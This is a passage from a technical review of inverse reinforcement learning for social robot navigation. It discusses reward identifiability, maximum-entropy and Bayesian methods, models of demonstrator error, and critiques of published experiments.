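The last sum depends on where the robot goes, which matters for navigation because planners that search a cost map usually do not discount. If a robot learns with a discount factor of 0.9 but plans without discounting, it receives a reward of 45 for entering the cell from the example above and a penalty of 50 for leaving it. Crossing the cell therefore carries a net penalty of 5, as much as five ordinary steps, even though no one had objected to robots crossing it.

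A change in the transitions can cause a worse failure. Suppose the method has learned a reward for each pair of state and action, and it assigns the bonus of 45 to driving forward through a doorway into that cell. In a building where the door is shut, driving forward leaves the robot where it is. The robot receives 45 at every step and never loses the 50, so its best policy is to push against the door forever.

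A demonstrator who sometimes errs actually narrows the range of possible rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), consider someone who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, of known strength $\lambda$, so that worse actions are rarer but still occur. If the recordings reveal the exact probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of every action, the rewards that fit are

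$$R(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

where $v$ is any function of the state. The terms with $v$ are shaping with the potential $-v$, so one free number per state remains. The inequalities for a perfect demonstrator leave much more open, because they show only which action is better. How often a person takes the worse path also shows how much worse it is.

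Demonstrations in more than one place can reduce the ambiguity further. Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations of the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine it up to a constant. But according to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), unless the environments satisfy a particular algebraic condition, some rewards that fit the experts in two of them still lead to a suboptimal policy in a third. Demonstrations from Schiphol and Frankfurt might therefore not be enough to determine how a robot should behave in Heathrow. Amin, Jiang and Singh study a robot that works through a sequence of tasks while a person provides a demonstration whenever its behaviour surprises them. They aim to keep the number of surprises low, which does not require the robot to identify the reward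 exactly.

### Choosing the reward with the widest margin

Most IRL methods pick one reward from the many that fit. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) gives the practical reason, which is that a set of feasible rewards is not enough to run an application. Ng and Russell's rule is to pick the reward that separates the observed policy from the alternatives as widely as possible. In the form that *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes, the method maximises the gap between the best action and the next-best one while favouring a sparse reward, meaning one that is zero in most states:

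$$\max_R \; \sum_s \Big[Q(s,a_1) - \max_{a \ne a_1} Q(s,a)\Big] - \lambda\sum_s |R(s)|$$

The reward must satisfy the optimality condition, and its entries must stay within a fixed bound, because otherwise scaling up the reward would increase the gap without limit. The objective and constraints form a linear programme, which a computer can solve efficiently.

The airport example shows a weakness of this rule. A single detour placed the crossing penalty $c$ between 1.98 and 10. The gap between the two paths is $0.9c - 1.78$, which grows with $c$, so without a sparsity term the rule returns 10. With a sparsity term $\lambda c$, it still returns 10 if $\lambda$ is below 0.9, but returns 1.98 if $\lambda$ is above 0.9. In both cases the number comes from a setting the designer chose. The demonstration gives no reason to prefer either end of the range to a value in between.

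A wide margin excludes the constant reward, for which the gap is zero. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* does this with a related rule that maximises the difference in expected reward between the expert and a deliberately poor policy, such as one that picks actions uniformly at random. The rule needs only a few samples of the poor behaviour. It is a sensible guard against a useless answer, but the size of the difference is not evidence of how strongly the demonstrator preferred the behaviour they showed. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm amounts to a MAP estimate under a particular prior that treats large rewards as unlikely.

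### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng avoid the choice by asking for less. Write $\mu_D$ for the feature totals in the demonstrations. Since a linear reward gives a policy the value $w^\top\mu(\pi)$, it follows for any weights that

$$\left|w^\top\mu_D - w^\top\mu(\pi)\right| \le \lVert w\rVert \, \lVert\mu_D - \mu(\pi)\rVert$$

Suppose the demonstrator's reward function has a weight vector of length at most 1, and the robot's feature totals are within 0.1 of the demonstrator's. The robot then earns at most 0.1 less reward than the demonstrator under that function, even if it never learns what the function is.

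This guarantee holds only where the demonstrations took place. A new building has no demonstrated totals to match, so the robot needs the weights there. Many behaviours also produce the same totals, as with the coin toss between two paths that averaged three intrusions.

### The maximum entropy distribution over paths

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed using the principle of maximum entropy to choose among behaviours. Their method selects the highest-entropy probability distribution over paths that matches the demonstrated feature totals. This distribution is the most spread out, so it favours no path more than the totals require. *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, 2016) extends the derivation to continuous movement. The derivation for a finite set of paths is as follows.

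Let $f(\xi)$ be the feature totals along path $\xi$ and $f_D$ their average over the demonstrations. The task is to maximise $-\sum_\xi P(\xi)\log P(\xi)$ subject to $\sum_\xi P(\xi) f(\xi) = f_D$ and $\sum_\xi P(\xi) = 1$. With a multiplier $w_i$ for each feature and a multiplier $\eta$ for the last constraint, setting the derivative with respect to $P(\xi)$ to zero gives

$$-\log P(\xi) - 1 + w\cdot f(\xi) + \eta = 0$$

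Solving for $P(\xi)$ and normalising yields

$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{\exp(w\cdot f(\xi))}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\xi'} \exp(w\cdot f(\xi'))$$

The multipliers have become the weights of a reward, and each additional unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. (If the robot's movements have random outcomes, this formula treats a lucky outcome as a choice. The version called maximum causal entropy corrects this.)

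The weights still have to fit the data. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is $L(w) = w\cdot f_D - \log Z(w)$, and the derivative of $\log Z$ is the expected value of the features, so

$$\nabla L(w) = f_D - \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}[f(\xi)]$$

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the demonstrated feature totals minus the expected ones. It is zero exactly when the two match, so Kretzschmar and colleagues can treat the maximum-entropy problem and ordinary maximum likelihood as the same problem.

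Computing the expected totals is the hard part, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of states. Henry, Vollmer and colleagues (2010), in *Learning to Navigate Through Crowded Environments*, use a method on a grid that avoids listing the paths. Its training loop, written here with rewards instead of costs, is:

1. Guess the weights $w$.
2. Working backwards from the goal, compute for each state $i$ the sum $Z'_i$ of $\exp(w\cdot f)$ over all paths from there to the goal.
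3. Working forwards from the start, compute the corresponding sum $Z_i$ over all paths from the start to state $i$.
4. The expected number of moves from $i$ to $j$ is $Z_i \exp(w\cdot f_{ij})\, Z'_j / Z'_{\text{start}}$. Multiply it by the features $f_{ij}$ of the move and add up over all moves to get the expected totals.
5. Adjust $w$ in the direction of demonstrated minus expected totals, and return to step 2 until the difference is close to zero.

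Suppose an operator in the airport hall takes the detour 8 times out of 10. Without discounting, the detour has a reward of $-7$ and the path through the group has a reward of $-4-c$. If the loop keeps the penalty per step at 1 and starts with $c = 3$, the paths tie, so the model's crossing rate is 0.5, while the operator's is 0.2. The operator's rate minus the model's is $-0.3$, so the loop lowers the weight on crossing, which raises $c$. The loop stops at $c = 4.39$, where the detour has a probability of 80%. If the operator takes the detour all 10 times, $c$ grows without limit unless the designer adds a penalty on large weights.

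The restriction to a step cost of 1 matters. Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, write that the maximum entropy principle ensures a unique solution to the problem of recovering the reward. Strictly, only the distribution over paths is unique. The weights are unique only if the features vary independently across the available paths, and in this hall they do not, because every detour adds three steps and removes one crossing. Different pairs of weights therefore fit equally well, then disagree in a hall where the detour adds six steps:

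| Cost per step | Cost of crossing | Detours when they add 3 steps | Detours when they add 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 4.39 | 80% | 17% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 80% | 1% |

Maximum entropy removes the ambiguity about how to behave in the training hall, but not necessarily the ambiguity that matters in the next one.

### One set of weights or a distribution

Maximum entropy IRL and the Bayesian method of Ramachandran and Amir both assume a noisy demonstrator for whom better choices are exponentially more likely. Maximum entropy IRL applies the exponential to the total reward of a path, while Ramachandran and Amir apply it to the Q-value of each action and include a confidence parameter for how reliable the demonstrator is. Both methods can therefore learn from a demonstrator who occasionally cuts through a group of people.

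The maximum entropy method produces a distribution over paths, but not over $w$. The path distribution describes how much people's routes vary and doesn't measure uncertainty about their reward. An operator who takes 8 detours in 10 walks and one who takes 800 in 1,000 both yield $c = 4.39$. For the first operator, the recordings are more than half as likely under $c = 3.6$ as under $c = 4.39$, whereas for the second they are less likely by a factor of more than $10^{24}$. A robot that receives only the value 4.39 cannot distinguish these cases, so it cannot determine when to be cautious or ask for another demonstration.

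Deep versions, in which a neural network computes the reward of each cell, keep the form of the training signal. If $\mu_D$ and $\mathbb{E}[\mu]$ now count demonstrated and expected visits to each cell and $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the network, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L = (\mu_D - \mathbb{E}[\mu])\,\frac{\partial r_\theta}{\partial\theta}$$

plus a term that keeps the parameters small. The network raises the reward of cells that people visit more often than it expected. The ambiguity gets worse, however, since a network with many thousands of parameters can fit a handful of paths in a great many ways.

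### Early results in navigation

Henry and colleagues tested whether a robot could learn to move with a crowd. Their features were the distance travelled, four bins for the density of people, and twelve bins for the speed and direction of nearby people relative to the robot. The robot saw only its surroundings, so it estimated the rest of the map statistically and replanned as it moved. The training paths came from a crowd simulator, and the learned weights favored walking with a stream of people over walking against it.

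Over six runs in a scene with opposing lanes of pedestrians, which was absent from the training data, the learned path lay on average 0.9 from a simulated person's path, compared with 1.4 for the shortest path (the paper gives no unit). The largest deviations were 2.3 and 3.3, respectively. This is a modest improvement over a weak baseline, since the shortest path ignores people. The simulated pedestrians' paths are also generated by minimising a cost function, so the experiment shows that IRL can approximate how a program built on the same assumption selects paths. It is weaker evidence about people, who may not minimise any cost function.

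Kretzschmar and colleagues modeled how real pedestrians move around each other. When two people meet in a corridor, each one's best path depends on the other's, which a fixed cost map handles badly. The model therefore assigns a probability to the joint path of everyone in the encounter, including the robot. It first assigns a probability to each combination of passing sides, using features such as whether someone passes on the left and whether someone walks through a group. Given the sides, a second maximum entropy distribution covers the exact paths, with features for travel time, speed, acceleration and clearance. The robot follows its own part of the most likely joint path, which it recomputes five times a second.

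They trained and tested the model on two sets of recordings. One contains 81 encounters from an hour in which four people walked between numbered places in a room. The team gave them newspaper articles to memorise so that they would not think about walking. The other set contains 71 encounters from 12 minutes at a hotel entrance. In cross-validation on both sets, the model predicted people's positions more accurately than the team's earlier method and two standard pedestrian models. Ten people then watched 40 animations each and judged whether a human had produced the movement. They accepted as human 79% of the real recordings, 68% of the new model's paths, 40% of the earlier method's and 35% of those from the social forces model, which treats pedestrians as particles that repel one another.

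A separate simulation compared the model with a conventional planner that assumes people keep walking at a constant velocity. The figures are averages over 10 scenarios:

| Method | Smallest distance to a person (m) | Average speed (m/s) | Time steps blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0% |
| Planner, 0.2 m planned clearance | 0.16 | 0.49 | 1% |
| Planner, 0.8 m planned clearance | 0.38 | 0.27 | 60% |

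The learned model kept nearly the same distance from people as the cautious planner while moving twice as fast. However, the test favoured the learned model because the pedestrians' movements came from recordings in which two people had made room for a third, and the planner under test took the third person's place. A model that expects people to step aside will do well when they have already done so. The team also drove a robotic wheelchair past people in an office corridor, where it changed its plan when a pedestrian kept to the side it had intended to use, but they did not measure a success rate for these demonstrations. The model's distance of 0.34 metres is also closer than the 0.45 metres at which personal space begins, so it learned to pass people efficiently at a distance that would count as an intrusion under a norm test.

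### Recent results in navigation

The narrow-crossing robot in *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* learned from only 15 demonstrations, which leave the reward of most cells undetermined. To compensate, the method generates extra paths from random starting points near the demonstrated ones and penalises rewards that differ sharply between neighbouring cells. Like the margin, this penalty is a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit, and it favours smooth ones. Smoothness is a plausible assumption on open floor but less so at the edge of a conversation, where moving half a metre can mean interrupting someone instead of passing behind them.

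The test used 13 new combinations of start and goal positions, with five runs of each. The robot succeeded in about 92% of the 65 runs with smoothing (roughly 60) and 82% without it (roughly 53). A standard collision-avoidance controller got stuck in all but three of the 13 situations. A simple rule provides a more informative comparison. If nobody has moved for 10 seconds, the robot goes back to the start and lets the person through. This rule also succeeded about 82% of the time, but the robot took about 30 seconds longer and delayed the person by about 20 seconds. The learned reward therefore mainly saved time, because the robot waited in a suitable place from the beginning. All 13 situations took place in the same scene as the training, so they do not test the ambiguity that appears in a new building.

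Earlier maximum entropy methods fit one reward to everybody in the crowd. Chandra and colleagues learn separate reward weights for each person, because some people care more about keeping clear of others and some more about arriving quickly. However, they make only one estimate of each person's weights, without measuring how uncertain that estimate is. They predict how everyone will move by solving a game in which each person minimises their own cost, and they measure success by the average distance between predicted and actual positions.

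On widely used recordings of pedestrians, the average error was 0.23 metres, compared with 0.50 metres for the single-reward method and 0.21 metres for the best neural networks trained only to predict paths. On Speedway, a new dataset from a busy campus intersection, the error was 0.26 metres, compared with 0.40 metres for the single-reward method and 0.29 metres for the best competing network. The abstract describes the improvement on Speedway as more than twofold, but the reduction from 0.40 to 0.26 metres is 35%.

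The Speedway result deserves some caution. The dataset has 500 scenes with three people each, but Chandra and colleagues assembled them from 20 individual walks, five in each direction, by forming every combination. Many scenes probably combine people who never reacted to one another, so they may not test how well the method captures interaction. The same walks may also have appeared in both the training and test scenes. The study measured only predictions, and a robot in the crowd would change how people walk, so low error on recordings without a robot does not show that the learned rewards would guide one well.

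## Why human demonstrations are suboptimal and how the error is modelled

An operator who takes the detour 8 times out of 10 and cuts through the group twice has probably made some mistakes, but the recordings do not show which walks they were. The suboptimality of a path $\xi$ under a reward $R$ is the value of the best available path minus the value of the path the demonstrator took:

$$\text{SubOpt}(\xi, R) = \max_{\xi'} R(\xi') - R(\xi)$$

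As before, the detour is worth $-7$ without discounting, and the path through the group is worth $-4-c$. If $c$ is 5, each demonstration that crosses the group is worth 2 less than the detour. If $c$ is 1, crossing is the better choice and each detour is worth 2 less. The robot can't discard the bad demonstrations because it would need to know the reward to identify them, so it needs a model of how people err.

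### Where the errors come from

A joystick causes the simplest kind of error. The operator means to pass one metre from someone but passes at 0.8 or 1.2 metres, more or less at random.

A limited view causes a different kind of error. An operator who steers by the robot's camera may miss a group of people behind a pillar, even though the laser scanner has already detected them. The path was sensible given what the operator saw, but the recording pairs it with all the sensor data.

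People also plan only a limited time ahead, so an operator may head for a gap that closes five seconds later. Ramachandran and Amir simulated a demonstrator with this limitation, which maximised reward over slightly fewer steps than the task's horizon, and another that stopped learning shortly before reaching the optimal policy. In random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, their Bayesian method recovered both demonstrators' rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm did.

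Some paths are optimal for the demonstrator but not for the robot. A person can sidestep between two suitcases, but a robot with two driven wheels has to make a slow series of turns to get through the same gap.

People also take suboptimal paths when they have an aim other than reaching a destination efficiently. *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) gives the example of taxi drivers. A few experienced drivers take detours to raise the fare, and drivers without a passenger are looking for one instead of heading for a destination. New drivers, by contrast, take poor routes because they misjudge the roads.

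Demonstrations can also be suboptimal because of their set-up. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, cite a 1995 list of five sources of suboptimality, one of which is a scenario too limited to generalise from. For example, an operator who only drives the robot through an empty hall may do so perfectly but teach it nothing about navigating around groups of people.

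### Demonstrations chosen to teach

A demonstrator can also choose a worse path on purpose, because the robot can learn more from it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a person makes two office items while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples, or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so an expert would make two staples. The robot would infer that staples matter more and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the demonstration is worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

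Their main experiment is about navigation. A simulated person steers a robot across a grid for the first half of the available time, and then the robot starts from a random cell and acts alone. The reward is a weighted sum of features, each of which peaks at a known point and fades with distance. An expert demonstrator goes straight to the cell with the highest reward and stays there. The instructive demonstrator picks the path that maximises

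$$w^\top f(\xi) - \eta\,\lVert f_w - f(\xi)\rVert^2$$

where $f(\xi)$ holds the path's feature totals, $f_w$ holds the totals that the robot would expect from someone with the true weights $w$, and $\eta$ sets how much reward to give up for the sake of teaching.

In the example shown, the grid has two areas of high reward. The instructive path visits both, so it earns less than the expert's path, which stays at the better one. From the expert's path, the robot learned little beyond where the highest reward was. Over 500 random rewards, with either 3 or 10 features, robots that had watched the instructive paths later lost less reward and inferred weights closer to the true ones than robots that had watched the expert's. However, the teacher in this experiment knew exactly how the robot would interpret the path, and airport operators don't.

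The robot could allow for the possibility that the person is teaching, but this is risky. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare a literal robot, which assumes that people simply pursue the reward, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes that they are teaching. They prove that a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a non-teacher. In their proof, the literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a non-teacher, because the teacher adapts to it. With a non-teacher, the literal robot also does at least as well as the pedagogic one, because it is by definition the best response to a non-teacher.

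They also used data from 60 people who moved through grids of coloured tiles, where each colour was either safe or cost two points. Some participants knew that a learner would see their path, and they tended to loop over safe tiles to show that the tiles were safe. The literal robot inferred the reward more accurately from both groups, although the difference was not statistically significant for those who knew about the learner. One likely reason is that these participants taught inconsistently, since the teaching model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did.

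The teaching model predicted the teachers' paths better but inferred the reward less accurately. A model predicts well if it gives the paths high probability under the right reward, but to infer that reward it must also give them lower probability under the wrong ones. For an airport robot, it seems reasonable to encourage operators to teach but to interpret their paths as ordinary imperfect attempts.

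### When the model allows no errors

Suppose each step has a penalty of $u$ and crossing a group has a penalty of $c$, where neither is negative. In one hall, the detour around a group adds 3 steps, but the operator's thumb slips and the robot goes through the group. If we assume the operator never errs, this path implies that $c$ is at most $3u$. In another hall, where the detour adds 6 steps, the same operator goes around the group, which implies that $c$ is at least $6u$. Both conditions hold only if $u$ and $c$ are zero, which makes all paths equally good.

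One slip has ruled out every informative reward, and a hundred more careful detours would not bring any of them back. (Allowing negative costs would only let in operators who enjoy both delays and interrupting people.)

### The noisy-choice likelihood

Bayesian IRL makes bad choices improbable instead of impossible. The exponential rule of Ramachandran and Amir is:

$$P(a \mid s,R) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a,R))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q^*(s,a',R))}$$

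When the confidence parameter $\beta$ is 0, all actions are equally likely, and as $\beta$ goes to infinity, only the best ones remain possible. The likelihood of a whole demonstration is the product of the action probabilities over its steps.

The likelihood's denominator depends on $R$, so the robot must keep it when comparing rewards. Ramachandran and Amir treat it as a constant and drop it when they analyse their sampling algorithm. Without it, the likelihood rises whenever all Q-values rise, so the best-fitting reward takes the highest permitted value everywhere and is uninformative.

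With two actions, the formula reduces to $1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the Q-value of the first action minus that of the second. For the detour against the path through the group, $\Delta = c - 3$. The probability of the detour is then:

| Crossing penalty | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 4$ ($\Delta = 1$) | 55% | 73% | 99.3% |
| $c = 8$ ($\Delta = 5$) | 73% | 99.3% | nearly 100% |

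An operator who takes the detour 73% of the time may be fairly reliable with a slight dislike of crossing, or unreliable with a strong one. Observing the same operator in a second hall, where the detour adds 6 steps and $\Delta$ is $c-6$, would distinguish these cases, because the two detour rates together determine both $\beta$ and $c$.

However, demonstrations cannot separate $\beta$ from the scale of the whole reward, no matter how many halls they cover. Multiplying the step cost and the crossing penalty by 10 multiplies every Q-value by 10, and dividing $\beta$ by 10 cancels the change exactly, so the demonstrations identify only the product of $\beta$ and the reward.

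Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention. The examples here set the cost of a step to 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires all rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) folds $\beta$ into the weights, and its simulated demonstrators put a weight of 50 or 80, depending on the robot, on every feature they care about. Because these conventions differ, a $\beta$ of 5 in one paper and 50 in another does not show whose demonstrators were more reliable.

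The choice of $\beta$ also interacts with the prior on $c$. If the prior limits $c$ to 10 and the designer sets $\beta$ to 0.1, the highest detour probability the model can produce is 67%, so it cannot fit an operator who takes the detour 95% of the time.

### What the likelihood assumes

The formula assumes that the demonstrator is pursuing the reward the robot should learn. Ramachandran and Amir state this assumption and exclude, for example, demonstrators who try out actions to explore. An operator who is still getting used to the joystick does this. Practice runs are easy to discard if someone has labelled them. If no one has, the model can include the possibility that a given path is unreliable, as in the model by Zheng and colleagues.

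Ramachandran and Amir also assume a fixed policy, in which the probability of each action depends only on the current state. But operators improve over the first few runs and get tired later, and an operator who has already waited for two groups of people may push past the third. A separate $\beta$ for each session can account for practice and fatigue, but modelling impatience requires a state that includes how long the robot has waited.

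Independence between steps looks harder to defend. Suppose an operator overlooks a group and drives towards it for ten steps, each of which is worse by 1 than turning away. At $\beta = 1$, each step has a probability of 27% under the model, and the full sequence has a probability of about two in a million. If operators overlook a group on one run in twenty, the model underestimates the probability of this mistake by a factor of 25,000, which biases inference towards rewards that encourage driving at people. Giving the whole path a single reliability solves most of this problem, because one oversight then counts as one error.

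The model also implies that people err less when more is at stake, but the stakes are highest when an operator steers between two people in a doorway, which is also where the joystick is least adequate. A $\beta$ that depends on the situation would help, but it would add parameters to estimate. A related weakness is that the formula treats nearly identical paths as separate options. If three nearly identical detours are each exactly as good as one path through the group, it gives the detours a combined probability of 75%. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that this kind of choice rule suits distinct options better than robot paths, many of which are almost the same.

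Finally, $Q^*$ uses the true transition probabilities, which assumes that the demonstrator knows how the robot moves. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) argues that behaviour which looks suboptimal may be nearly optimal given the person's mistaken beliefs about the dynamics, and notes that people tend to underestimate inertia. An operator who underestimates the robot's inertia brakes too late and stops too close to people, and the robot infers that stopping close is fine. The paper proposes inferring the person's beliefs about the dynamics from tasks with known goals, then using those beliefs to interpret other tasks. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) estimates the reward and the expert's beliefs together, with a prior on how accurate those beliefs are.

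$Q^*$ is also calculated as if the demonstrator will make no further mistakes. An operator who leaves extra room beside a wall because their hands are unsteady therefore appears to dislike walls. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a "soft" Q-value, which averages over the demonstrator's later noisy choices.

All these corrections still treat the remaining error as noise. According to *Human irrationality* (2021), treating a consistent bias as noise can be worse than learning nothing from the demonstrations.

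### Choosing β

Many studies leave $\beta$ out, which sets it to 1, or pick a fixed value by rule of thumb. Ghosal and colleagues instead measure it by telling people what the reward is, recording what they do, and choosing the $\beta$ that makes this behaviour most probable. For example, if an operator knows that each step loses one point and crossing loses four, and takes the detour on 8 walks out of 10, then $1/(1+e^{-\beta}) = 0.8$, so $\beta = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

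In simulated grid worlds, each demonstrator gave five demonstrations for each of four known rewards. Inference with the fitted $\beta$ was about as good as with the true value, and much better than with the default of 1 when the demonstrator was very noisy. Fitting also helped with real people, whose errors did not follow the model. One doubt about using this for navigation is that points measure how well an operator steers and plans, but not how often the operator forgets to be polite.

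The experiments also showed that overestimating $\beta$ does more harm than underestimating it. If a demonstrator makes a choice that is $\Delta$ worse than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most $e^{-\beta\Delta}$. For a mistake with $\Delta = 5$, this limit is 0.7% at $\beta = 1$ and about one in 70 billion at $\beta = 5$. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side.

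They also offer a proof that a low $\beta$ is harmless with a perfect demonstrator, but it relies on the true reward having the highest likelihood whatever $\beta$ the robot assumes, which is not true in general. For example, if the true $c$ is 4 and the operator always takes the detour, a robot that assumes $\beta = 1$ will favour the largest $c$ in its range, as maximum entropy IRL does. The experiments support the advice better than this proof does.

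$\beta$ can also be set too low. In the navigation experiment of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot lost the least reward when it assumed an intermediate $\beta$. It learned nothing from the path when $\beta$ was very low, and when $\beta$ was very high it expected many different rewards to lead to the same path, so the teacher could not show it which one was right.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, infer $\beta$ from the demonstrations along with the reward. This requires a fixed scale for the reward. A low estimate of $\beta$ then means that no reward the robot can represent explains the behaviour well. The person may be demonstrating carelessly, or may care about something for which the robot has no feature, such as the view of an information monitor.

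The best kind of feedback to ask for also depends on $\beta$. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes demonstrations and five other kinds of feedback, including ratings and corrections, as choices from a set of options, so the same likelihood can cover them all. Using the same $\beta$ for all of them is hard to justify, because it is easier to say which of two paths is better than to drive the better one. Ghosal and colleagues found that when people are very noisy, the robot learns more from comparisons between two paths than from demonstrations, even if $\beta$ is the same for both.

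### Mostly reliable, occasionally wrong

A single $\beta$ treats all demonstrations as equally reliable. If nine operators steer well and one is testing the joystick, the best single value is too low for the nine and too high for the tenth. Zheng and colleagues call this pattern sparse noise and replace $\beta$ in the likelihood with a separate reliability $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, for each action.

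They write $\alpha = e^{-z^2}$ and give $z$ a Laplace prior, a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and long tails. Most actions then have $z$ near 0 and a reliability near 1, but a few can have a large $z$ at little cost. At $z = 2$, where the reliability is 0.02, the Laplace density with their settings is 5% of its peak. A Gaussian prior of the same height at zero is at 0.09% of its peak there, so it resists writing off even an obviously bad action. The algorithm alternates between two steps until the results settle:

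1. Given the current reward, estimate the reliability of each action. Actions that the reward explains badly get a low value.
2. Given the reliabilities, estimate the reward again, with unreliable actions counting for less.

In grid worlds where 10% of the paths were highly unreliable, this method recovered rewards more accurately than both ordinary Bayesian IRL and a version of the method with a Gaussian prior. Zheng and colleagues used a single reliability value for each path in these tests. The simulated errors followed the pattern that the method assumes, so a good result was likely.

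The test on taxis is more informative. It used over 3,000 real trips on about 500 road segments in Shenzhen, and 10% of the training trips either carried no passenger or were obvious detours. The method again predicted the routes of ordinary trips best. Zheng and colleagues conclude that sparse noise is common in real routing data. This does not follow, because they put the unusual trips into the training set themselves.

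For a social robot, the greatest danger is that the method discards rare but correct behaviour. If only one operator in twenty meets a wheelchair user and gives them a lot of room, that path looks like an error under a reward learned from the other nineteen.

### Doing better than the teacher

If a demonstrator's errors are random, a robot can outperform the demonstrator. The operator who takes the detour 80% of the time with $c = 4.39$ gets an average reward of $-7.28$. A robot that learns the operator's reward function and plans without noise always takes the detour and gets $-7$.

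Chen and colleagues object that this works only when demonstrations are slightly suboptimal. They write that, in general, Bayesian and maximum entropy IRL cannot produce a policy much better than the demonstrations. This is because both methods give high rewards to what people do often. If every operator passes people at half a metre because the joystick is too coarse to do better, the robot will learn that half a metre is the right distance.

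Ranking the demonstrations is one way to learn a reward that favours paths better than any demonstrated. If a person prefers a path with 0.8 metres of clearance to one with 0.5, and one with 1.1 metres to both, a reward that rises with clearance explains the ranking. It also favours a clearance of 1.4 metres, which nobody demonstrated. Learning from rankings usually applies the two-option formula to the total rewards of two paths.

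A method called D-REX ranks paths without asking people to do so. It clones the demonstrator's policy, replaces a growing share of its actions with random ones, and assumes that more noise makes a path worse. Chen and colleagues criticise it for using only the order of the noise levels. With three paths of total reward $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, the ranking loss is smallest when $r_1 - r_2 = r_2 - r_3$, so the middle path's reward always ends up halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% therefore give the same result as 0%, 50% and 100%.

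Chen and colleagues measured how performance changes as noise is added to a policy in five Atari games and five simulated control tasks, and found that it falls along an S-shaped curve. Their method learns an initial reward and policy from the demonstrations, runs the policy with different amounts of noise, and fits an S-curve to the scores. It then trains a new reward to match the curve. In three simulated robot tasks, the resulting policies earned 2.6 to 3.4 times as much reward as the demonstrations, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 times for D-REX. Both results probably overstate what a user would get in practice, because Chen and colleagues ran each method's reward learning five times and kept the reward closest to the true one, which a real user does not know. They also taught a robot arm to play a topspin stroke in table tennis from five deliberately mediocre demonstrations, and its successful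 strokes returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations did.

This approach seems less suited to social navigation. Unlike a faster return, more clearance is better only up to a point, and a ranking of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1 metres does not show how much clearance is best. Injected noise makes a robot both arrive later and intrude on more people, so a ranking by noise does not show how much delay is acceptable to avoid one intrusion.

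Failed demonstrations provide different information. Good paths stay away from people, so they leave the reward close to people largely undetermined. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, extend maximum entropy IRL to use both kinds. The learned policy has to match the feature totals of the successes and stay away from those of the failures. The reward weights are a sum $w_D + w_F$, where $w_D$ comes from the successes and

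$$w_F = \frac{\mu(\pi) - \mu_F}{\lambda}$$

compares the feature totals of the current policy with those of the failures. If the failures average 6 intrusions and the robot's current policy averages 2, the weight on intrusions becomes more negative, and the next policy intrudes less. The constant $\lambda$ starts out large, so that failures hardly count at first, and then shrinks.

They applied this to a telepresence robot that had to approach one person while avoiding another. An expert drove 47 good paths in a 5 by 5 metre room. For safety, the 59 bad paths came from a simulator, in which someone deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood next to them. The method matched the good behaviour better than ordinary IRL did and avoided the bad behaviour about as well.

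Nobody knows the true reward for these recordings, so Shiarlis and colleagues learned one reward from the good paths and another from the bad paths. They treated both as the true rewards and tested the methods on new paths generated from them. The test therefore measures how well the methods recover rewards that IRL had already produced. They did not run the learned policy on a robot.

Labels also reflect the labeller's own idea of a norm. Following someone counts as a failure here, although it is sensible in a dense crowd.

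### Declaring how bad each demonstrator is

Kim and colleagues do not use a noise model. Instead, the user specifies an upper limit on how suboptimal each demonstrator's behaviour is on average, and the method keeps every reward consistent with all the limits.

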